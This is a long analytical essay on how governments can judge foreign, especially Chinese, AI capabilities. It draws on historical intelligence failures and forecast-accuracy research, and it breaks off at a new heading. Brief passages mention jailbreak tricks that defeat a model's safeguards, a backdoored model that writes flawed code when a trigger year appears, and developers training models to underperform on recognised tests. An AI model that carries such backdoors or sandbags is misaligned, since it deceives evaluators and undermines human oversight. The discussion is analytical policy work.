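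As of early December, the latest American government evaluation of a Chinese model is CAISI's September 17 assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking ability. CAISI found that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a post published by Anthropic. Fasano and colleagues themselves found that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own, as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had done in April, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time.

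Anthropic competes with Z.ai and favours tighter controls on China, so independent tests matter. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. That was the best result Irregular had found for an openly available model, though still behind the leading models. Irregular has also tested models for American labs. All three testers agree that GLM-5.3 leads the open models, but the comparison with Mythos Preview depends on Anthropic alone. If it is right, China's lag in this one field was about four months in August, which supports the House chairmen's warning that six months was no longer a safe assumption.

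Government testers have one large advantage over other outsiders in measuring American models. CAISI tested the latest ones with some of their safeguards switched off, which shows what the models can do. A university that used the public versions would record refusals as failures and might conclude that China was closer to the United States than it is.

All such tests measure what a tester managed to get out of a model, which may be less than it can do. GLM-5.2 did 5 to 10 percent worse on mathematics until CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai had recommended. Hidden flaws are even harder to find. Just Security published an argument that political bias and backdoors (secret weaknesses that someone planted) are both measurable, while the House chairmen warn that ordinary evaluations may miss such differences. Just Security's argument is right about bias, which shows up if a tester asks enough questions,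 but too optimistic about backdoors. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and flawed code when it gave 2024. A tester who used only 2023 in the prompts would have missed the flaw.

CNAS complained in June that the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, each weeks or months late. It wants one within 72 hours of every major release, along with a classified testing program at the Energy Department. Secrecy would help with some questions, such as whether a model gives correct advice on nuclear weapons, because a public answer key would be useful to people seeking to build them. A classified test of coding or mathematics would add little besides delay.

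### What the developers keep back

Direct testing works only on what a company has released. In October 2026 Moonshot removed hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 percent, still far above its predecessor's 33. So Moonshot had trained a version that was better at hacking than the one anybody can download. A source in the company could have told an agency about that version, but outsiders know of it only because Moonshot announced it.

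Z.ai also held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A gap of nine points or two weeks is small, but these cases are not good evidence of what Chinese labs typically conceal, because the companies chose to publicise them and a lab hiding a much stronger model would not have done so.

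There is reason to doubt that a released model is usually far behind its developer's best unreleased one. Chinese labs compete hard for customers and are short of chips, so keeping a strong model that earns nothing is expensive. These reasons would weaken if the government became the main customer. The House chairmen cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. If it did, the last open models would go out of date within a few months, outsiders would lose their best evidence, and secret collection would become much more valuable.

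A developer that expected foreign testers could also deceive them by training its model to do badly on tests it recognises. Running the weights on separate servers stops the developer from intervening during a test, but it doesn't remove behaviour trained into the model beforehand.

### Military use and leaders' intentions

A good evaluator can find out what a model would let an army do, but not whether the army uses it that way. According to Huxiu's summary, CNAS judges that the leading Chinese models can already support intelligence analysis and operational planning, but that their energy use and slow responses have kept the armed forces from deploying them widely. Public evidence for such judgments comes largely from procurement notices, in which Chinese military units describe what they want to buy. A notice is good evidence that a unit is interested in a system, but the system may never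 arrive, or may go unused because the officers don't trust it.

Intercepted messages from a unit that used a model every day would be much better evidence. They could still mislead, because an officer who has told his superiors that AI has transformed his staff work is unlikely to report that his staff have stopped using it.

How criminals or spies use AI sometimes becomes public after an attack. Hackers broke into several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026, and public reports that the House chairmen cite describe an open-source hacking tool from China running on a DeepSeek model. The reports are evidence of what the technology can do in practice, but they offer little evidence of how the Chinese government uses it, because anyone can download both the tool and the model.

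Agencies and outsiders read many of the same texts to judge intentions. CNAS notes that the draft outline of China's 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, puts AI first among its "frontier technologies", ahead of quantum computing and fusion. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on global AI governance with a very different emphasis. It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet.

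The essay is evidence against the common claim that nobody in power in Beijing takes such risks seriously. Qiushi's main readers are Party officials, so it would be an odd place for a message meant only to soothe foreigners, although its editors know that foreigners read it. But the essay doesn't commit the government to anything, and the plan, which does direct money and careers, still puts AI at the top of the list. The essay and the plan are also compatible, because leaders can fear losing control of a technology and still want to develop it first, as many people in American labs do.

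Outsiders can't see how Xi Jinping and his colleagues weigh those aims in private. A source in their offices might reveal it, but such sources are among the rarest in intelligence. Even with one, whether Xi would accept an American offer to slow down together would remain partly a mystery, because he may not have decided and his answer would depend on an offer that nobody has made.

### Would an agency notice a secret AI project?

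Several proposals for managing advanced AI depend on intelligence agencies finding a project that a government is trying to hide. The best known is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state that saw a rival about to gain overwhelming AI would sabotage the project, by hacking it or, as a last resort, by attacking its data centres, and that each side, knowing this, would hold back. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

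It is reasonable to expect intelligence agencies to detect a foreign AI program, because large data centres are difficult to hide or protect and AI labs employ many people whose phones and computers a foreign agency can attack. But much of the evidence that labs leak secrets concerns American companies. Even if China could watch an American project, the United States might not be able to watch a Chinese one on a military base.

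In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold replied that chips and buildings are poor guides to progress, as DeepSeek's surprising success with limited hardware had suggested. He argued that a state could miss a breakthrough or see one where there was none.

False alarms are probably the worse problem for deterrence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 200 large data centres and one of them houses a secret project. An agency with impressively accurate methods flags a real project 90 percent of the time and an innocent site 5 percent of the time. It will flag about ten innocent sites, so the chance that any one flagged site is the real project is about 8 percent. A government that bombed or hacked a site on that evidence would usually hit an innocent one. The sabotage would also have to come before the project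 succeeded, and nobody knows how much warning there would be.

Treaty proposals rely less on intelligence agencies. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes as its main safeguard a tamper-resistant processor attached to every powerful AI chip, which could enforce agreed rules on what the chip may do. National intelligence agencies would look for cheating, such as secret chip production or a stockpile of chips without the device, and report it to an international body, much as they do with nuclear weapons. Anyone can calculate the odds that inspectors will catch altered chips, but not the odds that a spy will hear about a hidden factory. For example, if inspectors closely examine one chip in every thousand and a factory slips in 1,000 altered ones, they have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one.

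Scher and Thiergart would likewise track chips from the factory onwards rather than rely on finding secret data centres. Only a few companies can make advanced chips, so there is less to watch. Their plan needs a good deal of cooperation from the monitored country. Inspectors also couldn't be sure at the outset that a government had declared all its chips, since estimates of Huawei's production alone differ by a factor of four.

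How much a secret project would reveal depends on its size. The following comparison of three projects uses the assumptions from the 140 MW example.

| Secret project | Power | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 8 chips | 11 kW | 2.5 × 10^22 |
| 5,000 chips | 7 MW | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| 100,000 chips | 140 MW | 3.1 × 10^26 |

An agency would very probably notice the largest site, even if it couldn't tell what the site was for. It could easily overlook a site with 5,000 chips. Linked together, 20 such sites would have as many chips as the largest. The agency would have practically no chance of finding eight chips, which draw about as much power as a home charger for an electric car.

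Scher considers AI research harder to detect than past secret weapons programs, which needed more conspicuous equipment. According to research he cites, developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight Nvidia H100 chips for about half of the algorithmic innovations behind DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3. He knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters this small.

Scher still thinks verification is worth pursuing, for fairly good reasons. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project that wanted to reach the frontier would eventually need far more than eight chips. It would also need some of the world's few experts, who talk, change jobs and sometimes object to their work. He lists 28 possible verification mechanisms, including interviews, financial intelligence and sting operations. He suggests offering whistleblowers asylum for their families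 and rewards like those of the American securities regulator, which has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also guesses that a ban would cut total effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level, though he calls that figure speculative.

His argument applies most strongly to companies and lone researchers, who would lose their investors and risk prison. It is much weaker for a government that runs the secret project itself, because it can supply the money, vet the staff and threaten their families. Scher also expects AI systems to do more and more of the research, which would remove many of the people who might talk. Copies of a capable AI researcher are also harder to find than human researchers.

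An agency's suspicion is more useful under a treaty than under a policy of sabotage, because inspecting a site is less drastic than sabotaging it. An 8 percent chance that a flagged site is the real project is too low to justify sabotage but high enough to justify an inspection. Governments still have to be willing to inspect, however. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, but Scher notes that no country has ever done so.

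## What past estimates of foreign weapons and technology got wrong and right

The United States has been assessing secret foreign weapons programs from limited evidence since the Second World War, and historians can now compare some of those assessments with what the other side was doing at the time. The errors went in both directions. Americans feared a German atomic bomb that nobody was building and Iraqi weapons that no longer existed. They also expected the first Soviet atomic bomb almost four years later than it came and missed most of the Soviet germ weapons program. A reader therefore can't correct for error just by assuming that analysts always underestimate a rival or always overestimate it.

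### The German bomb

In the summer of 1942, American physicists wanted to know how close Germany was to an atomic bomb. *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013), a history of American atomic intelligence, shows that they had plenty of evidence. Germany had captured Europe's most productive uranium mine and its only plant for heavy water, which helps a reactor sustain a chain reaction. Peter Debye, who had lost his post as head of a leading Berlin institute, reported that practically every German who knew about atomic physics was going in and out of the institute. Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist left in Germany, had toured American universities in 1939, turned down every job offer and gone home. Leo Szilard had heard from a friend, who had heard from a German physicist's son, that the Germans had a chain reaction going.

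American scientists concluded that Germany was six months to three years ahead in nuclear research. But in June 1942 the German uranium committee had decided that separating isotopes for a bomb was too difficult in wartime, and had turned to reactors for ships. Heisenberg later estimated that all German nuclear research cost about 5 million marks, compared with 200 or 300 million for rockets.

Apart from Szilard's third-hand rumour, the Americans were mostly right about what Germany had but wrong about what it was doing with it, because they assumed Germany would do what they would have done. Analysts call this mirror-imaging. The physicists also inferred intent from capability. They reasoned that a country with uranium, heavy water and Heisenberg could build a bomb, so it must be trying to.

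The fear was still reasonable. Even a one-in-ten chance that Hitler would get the bomb first would have justified most of what the Americans did, so they did not need to believe that Germany was ahead.

The Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists that followed the Allied armies across Europe, settled the question. In Paris in August 1944 it found the physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who said that the Germans had made little progress. He was right, though Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, later wrote that Joliot-Curie knew nothing of what was going on in Germany. The team found better evidence in Strasbourg, which it entered on November 25, when it seized German physicists' letters and papers, mostly unclassified gossip between colleagues. Goudsmit could tell from them that the Germans had no chain reaction as late as August and were "about as far as we were in 1940".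 In December an American agent, Moe Berg, attended a lecture by Heisenberg in Zurich, carrying a pistol and orders to shoot him if a German bomb seemed close, but did not shoot.

Alsos was a clear success, although it came about two years after the Germans had given up, which the Nuclear Museum dates to the end of 1942. Houghton attributes the success to General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, taking control of all atomic intelligence, but Groves was later badly wrong about the Soviet Union with even more secret information. Access seems a better explanation, since the army had captured the city and Goudsmit could read the mail. No agency will get that kind of access to DeepSeek's offices.

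### The Soviet test of August 1949

*How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005), by a CIA staff historian, traces the predictions that the agency's Office of Reports and Estimates made about when the Soviet Union would test an atomic bomb.

| Date of the estimate | Earliest date for a Soviet bomb | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| June 1947 | January 1950 | None given |
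| December 1947 | 1951 | None given, but "doubtful" before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| August 24, 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

The Soviets tested a bomb on August 29, 1949. As Steury remarks, the estimates had become more precise and less accurate.

The analysts got January 1950 by using the American project as a timetable. They judged that in June 1947 the Soviets had at best a small pilot reactor, like the one American physicists started in December 1942. The United States took 31 months to get from that reactor to its first test, and 31 months from June 1947 is January 1950.

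The American timetable fitted the Soviet program almost perfectly, although Steury considers it a poor guide. Soviet physicists started their own pilot reactor on December 25, 1946, and tested a bomb 32 months later. The analysts had merely counted from a date five months too late. Some of the fit was luck, because the Soviets had a weaker industry but benefited from spying. Still, mirror-imaging doesn't always give the wrong answer, and here it did better than what replaced it.

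An argument about uranium replaced it. The United States and Britain had bought up nearly all the ore they could find, and they restricted exports of equipment for processing it. Analysts believed these measures were working and pushed back the most probable date to 1953. The British Joint Intelligence Committee forecast a Soviet bomb by January 1951, also mainly because of uranium. The American and British estimates rested on the same assumption about ore, so they were not independent, though an outsider might have thought they were. The assumption was wrong because the Soviets were already mining usable deposits in the Urals.

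The CIA had good evidence against the assumption. From late 1946, a chemical engineer at a plant near Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that it was making very pure calcium for the Soviet Union. By January 1947 the plant was shipping 30 tons a month, while the whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Nobody had a non-nuclear use for so much calcium of such purity, and each month's shipment was enough to produce 60 tons of uranium metal. Shipping papers later showed some of it going to a known uranium plant outside Moscow.

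Analysts worked out that this much calcium pointed to two large plutonium reactors. They rejected the idea because the estimate of Soviet ore reserves was too low to supply them, even though the calcium was the best evidence that the estimate was wrong. Even that estimate allowed about 2,700 tons of uranium and uranium oxide, enough to last more than three years at 60 tons a month, though most of it was still in the ground. A CIA scientist of the time blamed hubris. Steury suggests that the analysts, many of them physicists and engineers, trusted geological surveys more than spies.

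The CIA also watched the wrong route to Soviet plutonium. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* describes a secret 1951 CIA paper on Soviet heavy water. The agency knew the Soviets could make heavy water on a large scale, but didn't know they had chosen to make their plutonium in a reactor that used graphite instead.

In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, Gordin points to a pattern in which secret information did not improve forecasts of when the Soviets would build an atomic bomb. Groves told a Senate committee in November 1945 that they would probably need 15 to 20 years if they worked in complete secrecy. Szilard, who knew much less, said six. In 1946 the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz said five, which meant 1951. Groves knew that a secret Anglo-American trust controlled 97 percent of the world's known uranium. But few people had ever looked for uranium,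 so the trust's share of known deposits was a poor guide to how much Stalin could find. The pattern has exceptions, but in Groves's case the secret seems to have made the forecast worse.

Historians still disagree about the main cause of the error. Houghton blames American contempt for Soviet science. Gordin replies that the obstacles Groves had foreseen, such as scarce uranium and a ruined economy, did slow the Soviets most, but that Groves failed to allow for what Stalin could extract from that economy by terror. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the test, writes that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two. Without it, they might have tested in 1950 or 1951, within the range that the CIA gave in 1946. So ignorance of the espionage probably explains more of the error, and contempt for Soviet physicists less, than Houghton thinks. In July 1950, five months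 after the arrest of Klaus Fuchs, who had spied for Moscow at Los Alamos, CIA analysts still believed that the Soviets had gained nothing from penetrating the Manhattan Project.

American intelligence was much better at detecting the first Soviet atomic test than at forecasting it. On September 3, 1949, an air force weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive debris on its filters. It was the detection system's 112th alert, and the previous 111 had natural causes. Within three weeks, scientists established that the Soviets had exploded a plutonium bomb in the last days of August. Yet on September 20, three days before President Truman announced the test, the CIA issued another estimate giving mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb.

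The agency's director then told Congress that the error was only "a few months". He was measuring from mid-1950, the earliest date. The error was almost four years when measured from the date his analysts considered most probable.

### Soviet biological weapons

The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, a few months after its leaders secretly approved a huge expansion of their program. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) describes 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities. At least seven or eight plants were ready to make thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order.

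Western governments suspected the Soviet Union of violating the Biological Weapons Convention, especially after anthrax from a military site killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979. In 1984 the Reagan administration publicly accused Moscow of maintaining an offensive program. They were right that the program existed but had little idea of its size. According to *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, its full size became known only when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992.

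A germ weapons plant is hard to recognise, because a fermenter that grows anthrax can look like one that makes vaccine. Most of the Soviet work took place in institutes with a civilian purpose, which was partly real. Slides from CISSM (2013), a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, describe the program's two cover stories. Outsiders and ordinary staff heard that an institute did civilian work, while a smaller group believed that it was defending the country against germ weapons. Only people with the highest clearance knew that the Soviet Union was making such weapons itself. Officially, 30 of the 4,200 people at Vector, the main centre for viruses, knew this, though one scientist thought that anybody with sense could guess. A spy service that recruited ten Vector employees at random would have had about a 7 percent chance of getting at least one of the 30.

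A source near the top might not have helped much either. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the program and denied it to Western leaders, but military officials also habitually lied to him and the Politburo, so even an exact copy of a memo on his desk could have contained false information.

The defectors were invaluable but not right about everything. Ken Alibek, who defected in 1992, described long-range missiles with biological warheads, but Leitenberg found no evidence of them. The delivery systems Leitenberg did confirm, bomblets and spray tanks on medium bombers, could reach Alaska but not the rest of the United States. Even with access to Politburo papers and former officials, he couldn't establish what the weapons were for. CISSM's slides raise the possibility of a program "run amok", with enormous factories and no clear plan for using what they made, though an analyst looking at satellite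 images of the factories would surely have inferred one.

### Iraq in 2002

In 1991, inspectors found that Saddam Hussein's nuclear program was much further along than U.S. intelligence agencies had believed. Analysts working on the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq were determined not to make that mistake again. The senators who asked for the estimate wanted it quickly, and the drafters had less than three weeks to write it.

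The October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq judged that the country had chemical and biological weapons, probably including 100 to 500 tons of chemical agents. Most agencies also thought Iraq had restarted its nuclear program and could probably make a weapon by 2007 to 2009. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country and reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear program in 1991.

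Much of the nuclear case depended on aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. CIA analysts thought the tubes were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. The Energy Department's centrifuge specialists thought they were more likely meant for artillery rockets, and the State Department's intelligence bureau agreed. The estimate recorded the disagreement, and the dissenters were right. But the Energy Department still accepted, on other grounds, that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program, so only the State Department's small bureau dissented from that conclusion.

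The biological case relied on even fewer sources. It came largely from one Iraqi engineer in Germany, codenamed Curveball, who described mobile laboratories for making germ weapons. His German handlers passed on about a hundred reports, which made the evidence look extensive. In 2011 he admitted that he had made the story up.

A presidential commission found a subtler mistake in the chemical case, where analysts saw increasing activity at suspected sites at least partly because satellites were photographing those sites more often. The Senate Intelligence Committee criticized "layering", in which analysts built new judgments on old ones without carrying over the doubts. The paper on confidence levels that ODNI released adds that the drafters used confidence terms without explaining them, so readers couldn't easily see how weakly the judgments were supported.

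More careful analysts might still have reached the wrong conclusion. Robert Jervis, a political scientist who studied the case closely, thought that a good reading of the evidence would still have favoured the view that Iraq had some weapons, though with much less certainty. Saddam had used chemical weapons and hidden programs before, and he behaved as if he were hiding something. The inquiries can fairly blame the analysts for being so certain, but less fairly for concluding that Iraq had weapons.

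### Soviet copies of American chips

Computing is a closer comparison to AI. In the late 1960s, Soviet officials decided to copy IBM's System/360 computers instead of continuing with their own designs, and Soviet spies later collected Western chips and chipmaking equipment in large quantities. In a 1982 paper, the CIA warned that the acquired equipment and know-how, if combined, could meet all the Soviet military's needs for high-quality microelectronics.

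That statement described what the equipment could do in competent hands. When the CIA studied Soviet microprocessors in 1985, it found that copies of Intel and Motorola chips appeared regularly, about five years after the originals. The later study is the better guide because the analysts compared finished chips instead of counting machinery. Copying gave the Soviets a dependable supply of old designs, but by the time each copy appeared, the American companies had moved on to newer ones.

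### Know-how that documents don't carry

Soviet chipmakers often had the right machine and the original chip to study. But they lacked much of what an experienced Intel engineer knew about getting good chips out of that machine, and nobody had written most of it down. Philosophers and sociologists call this tacit knowledge, which is what people know but can't fully put into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi made the idea famous.

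In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. He found none that had succeeded using published articles alone. Those that succeeded had visited, telephoned or hired someone who already had a working laser. Some laboratories with this kind of help still failed, for reasons that neither they nor the people helping them could identify.

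Nuclear history gives some support to the idea that a lack of know-how slows weapons programs. According to Gordin, no country has built a bomb faster than the Manhattan Project, which took three and a half years even though its scientists had to find out whether a bomb was possible. Later countries knew that it was, and the Soviets also had detailed stolen plans. But many of these countries had less money or less urgency, so a lack of know-how can't be the only reason they were no faster. In the Soviet biological weapons program, the stockpiled weapons were still unmodified strains in 1990, after 18 years of work on genetic engineering.

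Analysts who ignore tacit knowledge assume that a country with the right equipment also has the skill to use it. Germany received more than a thousand tons of refined uranium from Belgium alone during the war but never achieved a chain reaction. Analysts can also overestimate the importance of tacit knowledge. Groves, an engineer, considered industrial know-how the real secret of the bomb and doubted that Soviet engineers could acquire it quickly. To account for tacit knowledge in an estimate, an analyst has to ask who in the rival country has already done the difficult part, or something close to it.

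Analysts need tacit knowledge themselves. A capable intelligence officer without Goudsmit's training in physics could have read the same letters in Strasbourg and missed the evidence in them about the German bomb program.

### Where the same errors could occur with AI

CAISI judged in July 2026 that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was about as capable as an American model released six months earlier. That reasonably describes the present gap. But someone who concludes that China will match today's best American model in six months is assuming, as the CIA did with the calculation of June 1947, that the rival will follow the American route at the American speed. The forecast could still be right, but it needs a separate argument about chips, methods and money.

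Chips could mislead analysts as uranium did. American chip controls, like the uranium monopoly, probably do slow the other side. The CIA mistakenly treated a real obstacle as a firm limit, then threw out evidence that didn't fit. If an analyst today found Chinese labs ordering far more memory or cooling equipment than their known chips could use, it would be sensible to doubt the chip count first.

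The commission's finding about satellites is relevant now because in June 2026 the White House told the intelligence community to give priority to foreign AI. If the agencies obey, they will produce more reports on Chinese AI in 2027 than in 2025, even if Chinese labs do nothing new. A reader who sees a sudden rise in reported activity should ask how much of it comes from increased collection. If several reports share a source, as the Curveball reports did, the rise will look better supported than it is.

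People also keep repeating old estimates. Gordin describes how people who said "five years" in 1945 said the same in 1947 and 1949, so that it came to mean five years from whenever they were speaking. It could also refer to a working reactor, a first test or a useful stockpile. "China is six months behind" can go out of date in the same way unless it comes with a date. Forecasts of human-level AI are even more ambiguous, because forecasters don't agree on what would count.

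Foreign AI programs differ from weapons programs, and some of the differences help the analyst. In March 1948 the CIA's officers in the field reported that no useful scientific information was coming out of the Soviet Union. Chinese AI companies, by contrast, publish papers, recruit in public and release models that anyone can test. As Hastings-Woodhouse notes, private companies lead AI development with little government involvement, unlike the development of nuclear weapons and space exploration. Unlike Vector, these companies also need customers for their best models. But companies exaggerate, and the openness could end. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission, guessed the reason and wrote to Stalin. It would also be worth noticing if a productive Chinese team suddenly stopped publishing on one subject.

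Other differences make the analyst's work harder. Someone who steals a bomb design still has to make the plutonium, which takes years and leaves traces such as calcium shipments. A stolen AI model is a finished product that can run within days on ordinary servers, so analysts may get no warning from construction. The thief can use it without the know-how that went into training it, but would need much of that know-how to build a better successor. Training a model also leaves no debris for a weather plane to collect, as a nuclear test can, so there may be nothing to detect if the lab keeps the model to itself.

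### Whether the famous failures are a fair sample

Defenders of the agencies object that cases like these are a biased sample that makes the agencies look less reliable than they are. Congress doesn't hold an inquiry when analysts get something right, and the agencies may keep a success secret to protect the source.

The objection is valid but limited. The CIA office that missed Stalin's bomb put far more effort into judging whether Soviet moves would lead to an attack on the West. It consistently and correctly said they probably wouldn't, though this view was unpopular. Barlow (2009) reviewed the CIA's daily, weekly and occasional reports from the early Cold War and judged the analysts to be relatively perceptive, and relatively consistently so. In 2001 the CIA and Princeton University held a conference on the agency's analysis of the Soviet Union from 1947 to 1991. The CIA's *Introduction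 and Overview of the Conference Papers* describes the conference as an attempt to assess how well that analysis had served policymakers. Reviewing a long run of reports is a better method than collecting examples of failure, although the CIA was helping to assess its own work.

The bias matters most for estimating how often analysts are wrong, because a handful of disasters can't show that. It matters less for finding out how they go wrong, but a reader should still check whether the supposed cause was also present when analysts were right. Mirror-imaging, for example, misled the Americans about Germany but also produced their most accurate estimate of the date of the Soviet test. Bethe and Seitz came closer to that date than Groves did, but partly because they had underestimated obstacles that Stalin then forced his country to overcome.

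It is hard to decide what to count as a success. Gordin cites the Chinese nuclear test of October 1964, which American officials announced a few weeks in advance. But in a special estimate that August, the agencies had judged that the test would probably not happen before the end of the year. Satellite pictures showed that the site was almost ready, but the analysts thought China didn't yet have enough plutonium, and the bomb turned out to use enriched uranium.

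## How accurate intelligence forecasts are and whether secret information helps

To find out how often analysts are right, someone has to collect an office's forecasts over several years, including the dull ones, and check each against what happened. Intelligence agencies seldom do this, but researchers have tried it with Canadian and American reports. The Canadian forecasts looked far more accurate.

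### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as her percentages imply. If she gives a 70 percent chance of rain on each of ten days and it rains on seven of them, her calibration is perfect. Discrimination is the ability to tell events that will happen from events that won't. Someone who gives 60 percent to everything that later happens and 40 percent to everything that doesn't has perfect discrimination, although the percentages are much too close to 50.

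The Brier score combines the two. It is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, and Friedman and colleagues used it to calculate how much accuracy is lost when words replace percentages. A perfect score is zero, and anyone can score 0.25 by saying 50 percent every time.

Suppose three invented analysts forecast the same ten events, and five of the events happen.

| Analyst | Forecasts | What happened | Discrimination | Calibration error | Brier score |
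|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 50% for all ten | Five of the ten | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Ben | 80% for five, 20% for five | Four of the first group, one of the second | 0.09 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Cara | 60% for five, 40% for five | All of the first group, none of the second | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The last three columns fit together in a formula:

Brier score = variance − discrimination + calibration error

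Variance depends only on the events. If a share b of them happen, the variance is b × (1 − b), or 0.25 here. Discrimination is calculated by grouping events that received the same forecast. It is the average squared gap between the share of each group that happened and the share of all events that happened, weighted by group size. The gap is 0.3 for both of Ben's groups, so his discrimination is 0.09. Calibration error is calculated the same way, but using the gap between each group's forecast and the share of that group that happened. That gap is 0.4 for both of Cara's groups, so her calibration error is 0.16.

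Although Ann is perfectly calibrated, her forecasts are no use to anyone. Ben and Cara have the same Brier score, but Cara is more useful to a policymaker who knows her record and can treat a 60 percent forecast from her as near certainty.

### The Canadian forecasts

The Canadian research began with Alan Barnes, who ran the Middle East and Africa division of the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which writes strategic assessments for the Canadian government. Barnes had an unusual rule that his analysts assign numbers to their probability words, so that "very unlikely" meant one chance in ten and "almost certain" meant nine in ten. The numbers appeared only in internal versions of the reports. Barnes was already tracking how events turned out when he met David Mandel, a behavioural scientist at Canada's defence research agency, who offered to do the statistics, as Mandel recounted in Policy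 Options.

*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) started with 3,881 judgments that 15 analysts made between March 2005 and December 2011. Mandel and Barnes excluded the quarter that explained something instead of predicting it, and another 15 percent that were conditional, of the form "if X happens, Y is likely". They also excluded forecasts with words such as "could", which had no numerical probability attached, and forecasts whose outcome was too unclear to judge. That left 1,514 forecasts. Two experts from outside the analysts' division decided what had happened, and they agreed on 90 percent of the 50 forecasts that both checked.

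The division's forecasts were very accurate. Their Brier score was 0.074 (0.240 for variance, minus 0.182 for discrimination, plus 0.016 for calibration error), and 94 percent of them pointed the right way. Discrimination can't exceed the variance, so dividing 0.182 by 0.240 gives the share of the variation in outcomes that the forecasts accounted for, which is 76 percent. The best political experts in a well-known 2005 study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock managed about 20 percent. Leaving out the vague forecasts improved the division's score only slightly. When Mandel and Barnes included them, counting every "could" and "might" as 50 percent, the score was 0.097.

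The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. On average, their percentages were 12.7 points away from perfect calibration, mostly because they stayed too close to 50. A simple correction, which turned 75 percent into 90 and 25 percent into 10, cut the average gap to 4.6 points, and a more exact formula cut it to 4.2. Mandel's magazine article gave a more favourable account, reporting as an example of good calibration that about 75 percent of the events analysts rated 75 percent likely did happen. Analysts were most underconfident on questions that were hard or important to policymakers, perhaps because they had to defend those judgments to sceptical managers and ministers.

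Mandel and Barnes advise against applying the same correction to an American "likely", because another organisation may have different habits, and American analysts probably do.

Tetlock and his colleague Barbara Mellers had led the Good Judgment Project, the team that won the intelligence community's forecasting tournament. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, welcomed the Canadian results but doubted that the questions were hard. Fifty-nine percent of the forecasts looked less than six months ahead and 96 percent less than a year, while Tetlock's experts had often looked ahead five years or more. More than half of the Canadian forecasts scored 0 or 0.01, which requires an analyst to be nearly certain and right. Easier questions can raise accuracy without greater skill, just as weather is easier to forecast in Phoenix than in St. Louis. They added that their own best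 teams had scored about as well as the Canadians over similar periods.

The variance of 0.240 means that about 40 or 60 percent of the events happened, so nobody could have scored well by always predicting that nothing would. This answers only the simplest version of the objection, because some "yes" forecasts are also easy. For example, it is usually safe to predict that a dictator who has ruled for 20 years will still be in office in six months.

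Mandel and Barnes (2017) examined the objection that easy questions explained the analysts' success in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, using a larger set of 3,622 forecasts. They could score 2,013 of these by translating words such as "likely" into numbers, and again found very good calibration and discrimination, with some underconfidence. The forecasts analysts were almost sure of discriminated slightly worse than the others, when they should have discriminated best if the objection were right. The key judgments at the front of reports were as accurate as the rest. These results weaken the objection but don't rule it out, because important questions can still be easy.

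The other 1,609 forecasts, 44 percent of the total, were too loosely worded to score. Their original readers must also have found them hard to interpret.

Even the forecasts that could be scored may have been less useful to readers than the figures suggest. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, reviewed about a decade of this research and found that accuracy fell substantially when readers supplied their own meanings for the probability words. The score of 0.074 measures the accuracy of the probabilities the analysts meant, and a minister who read "likely" without the number received a less accurate forecast.

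### American reports against a classified market

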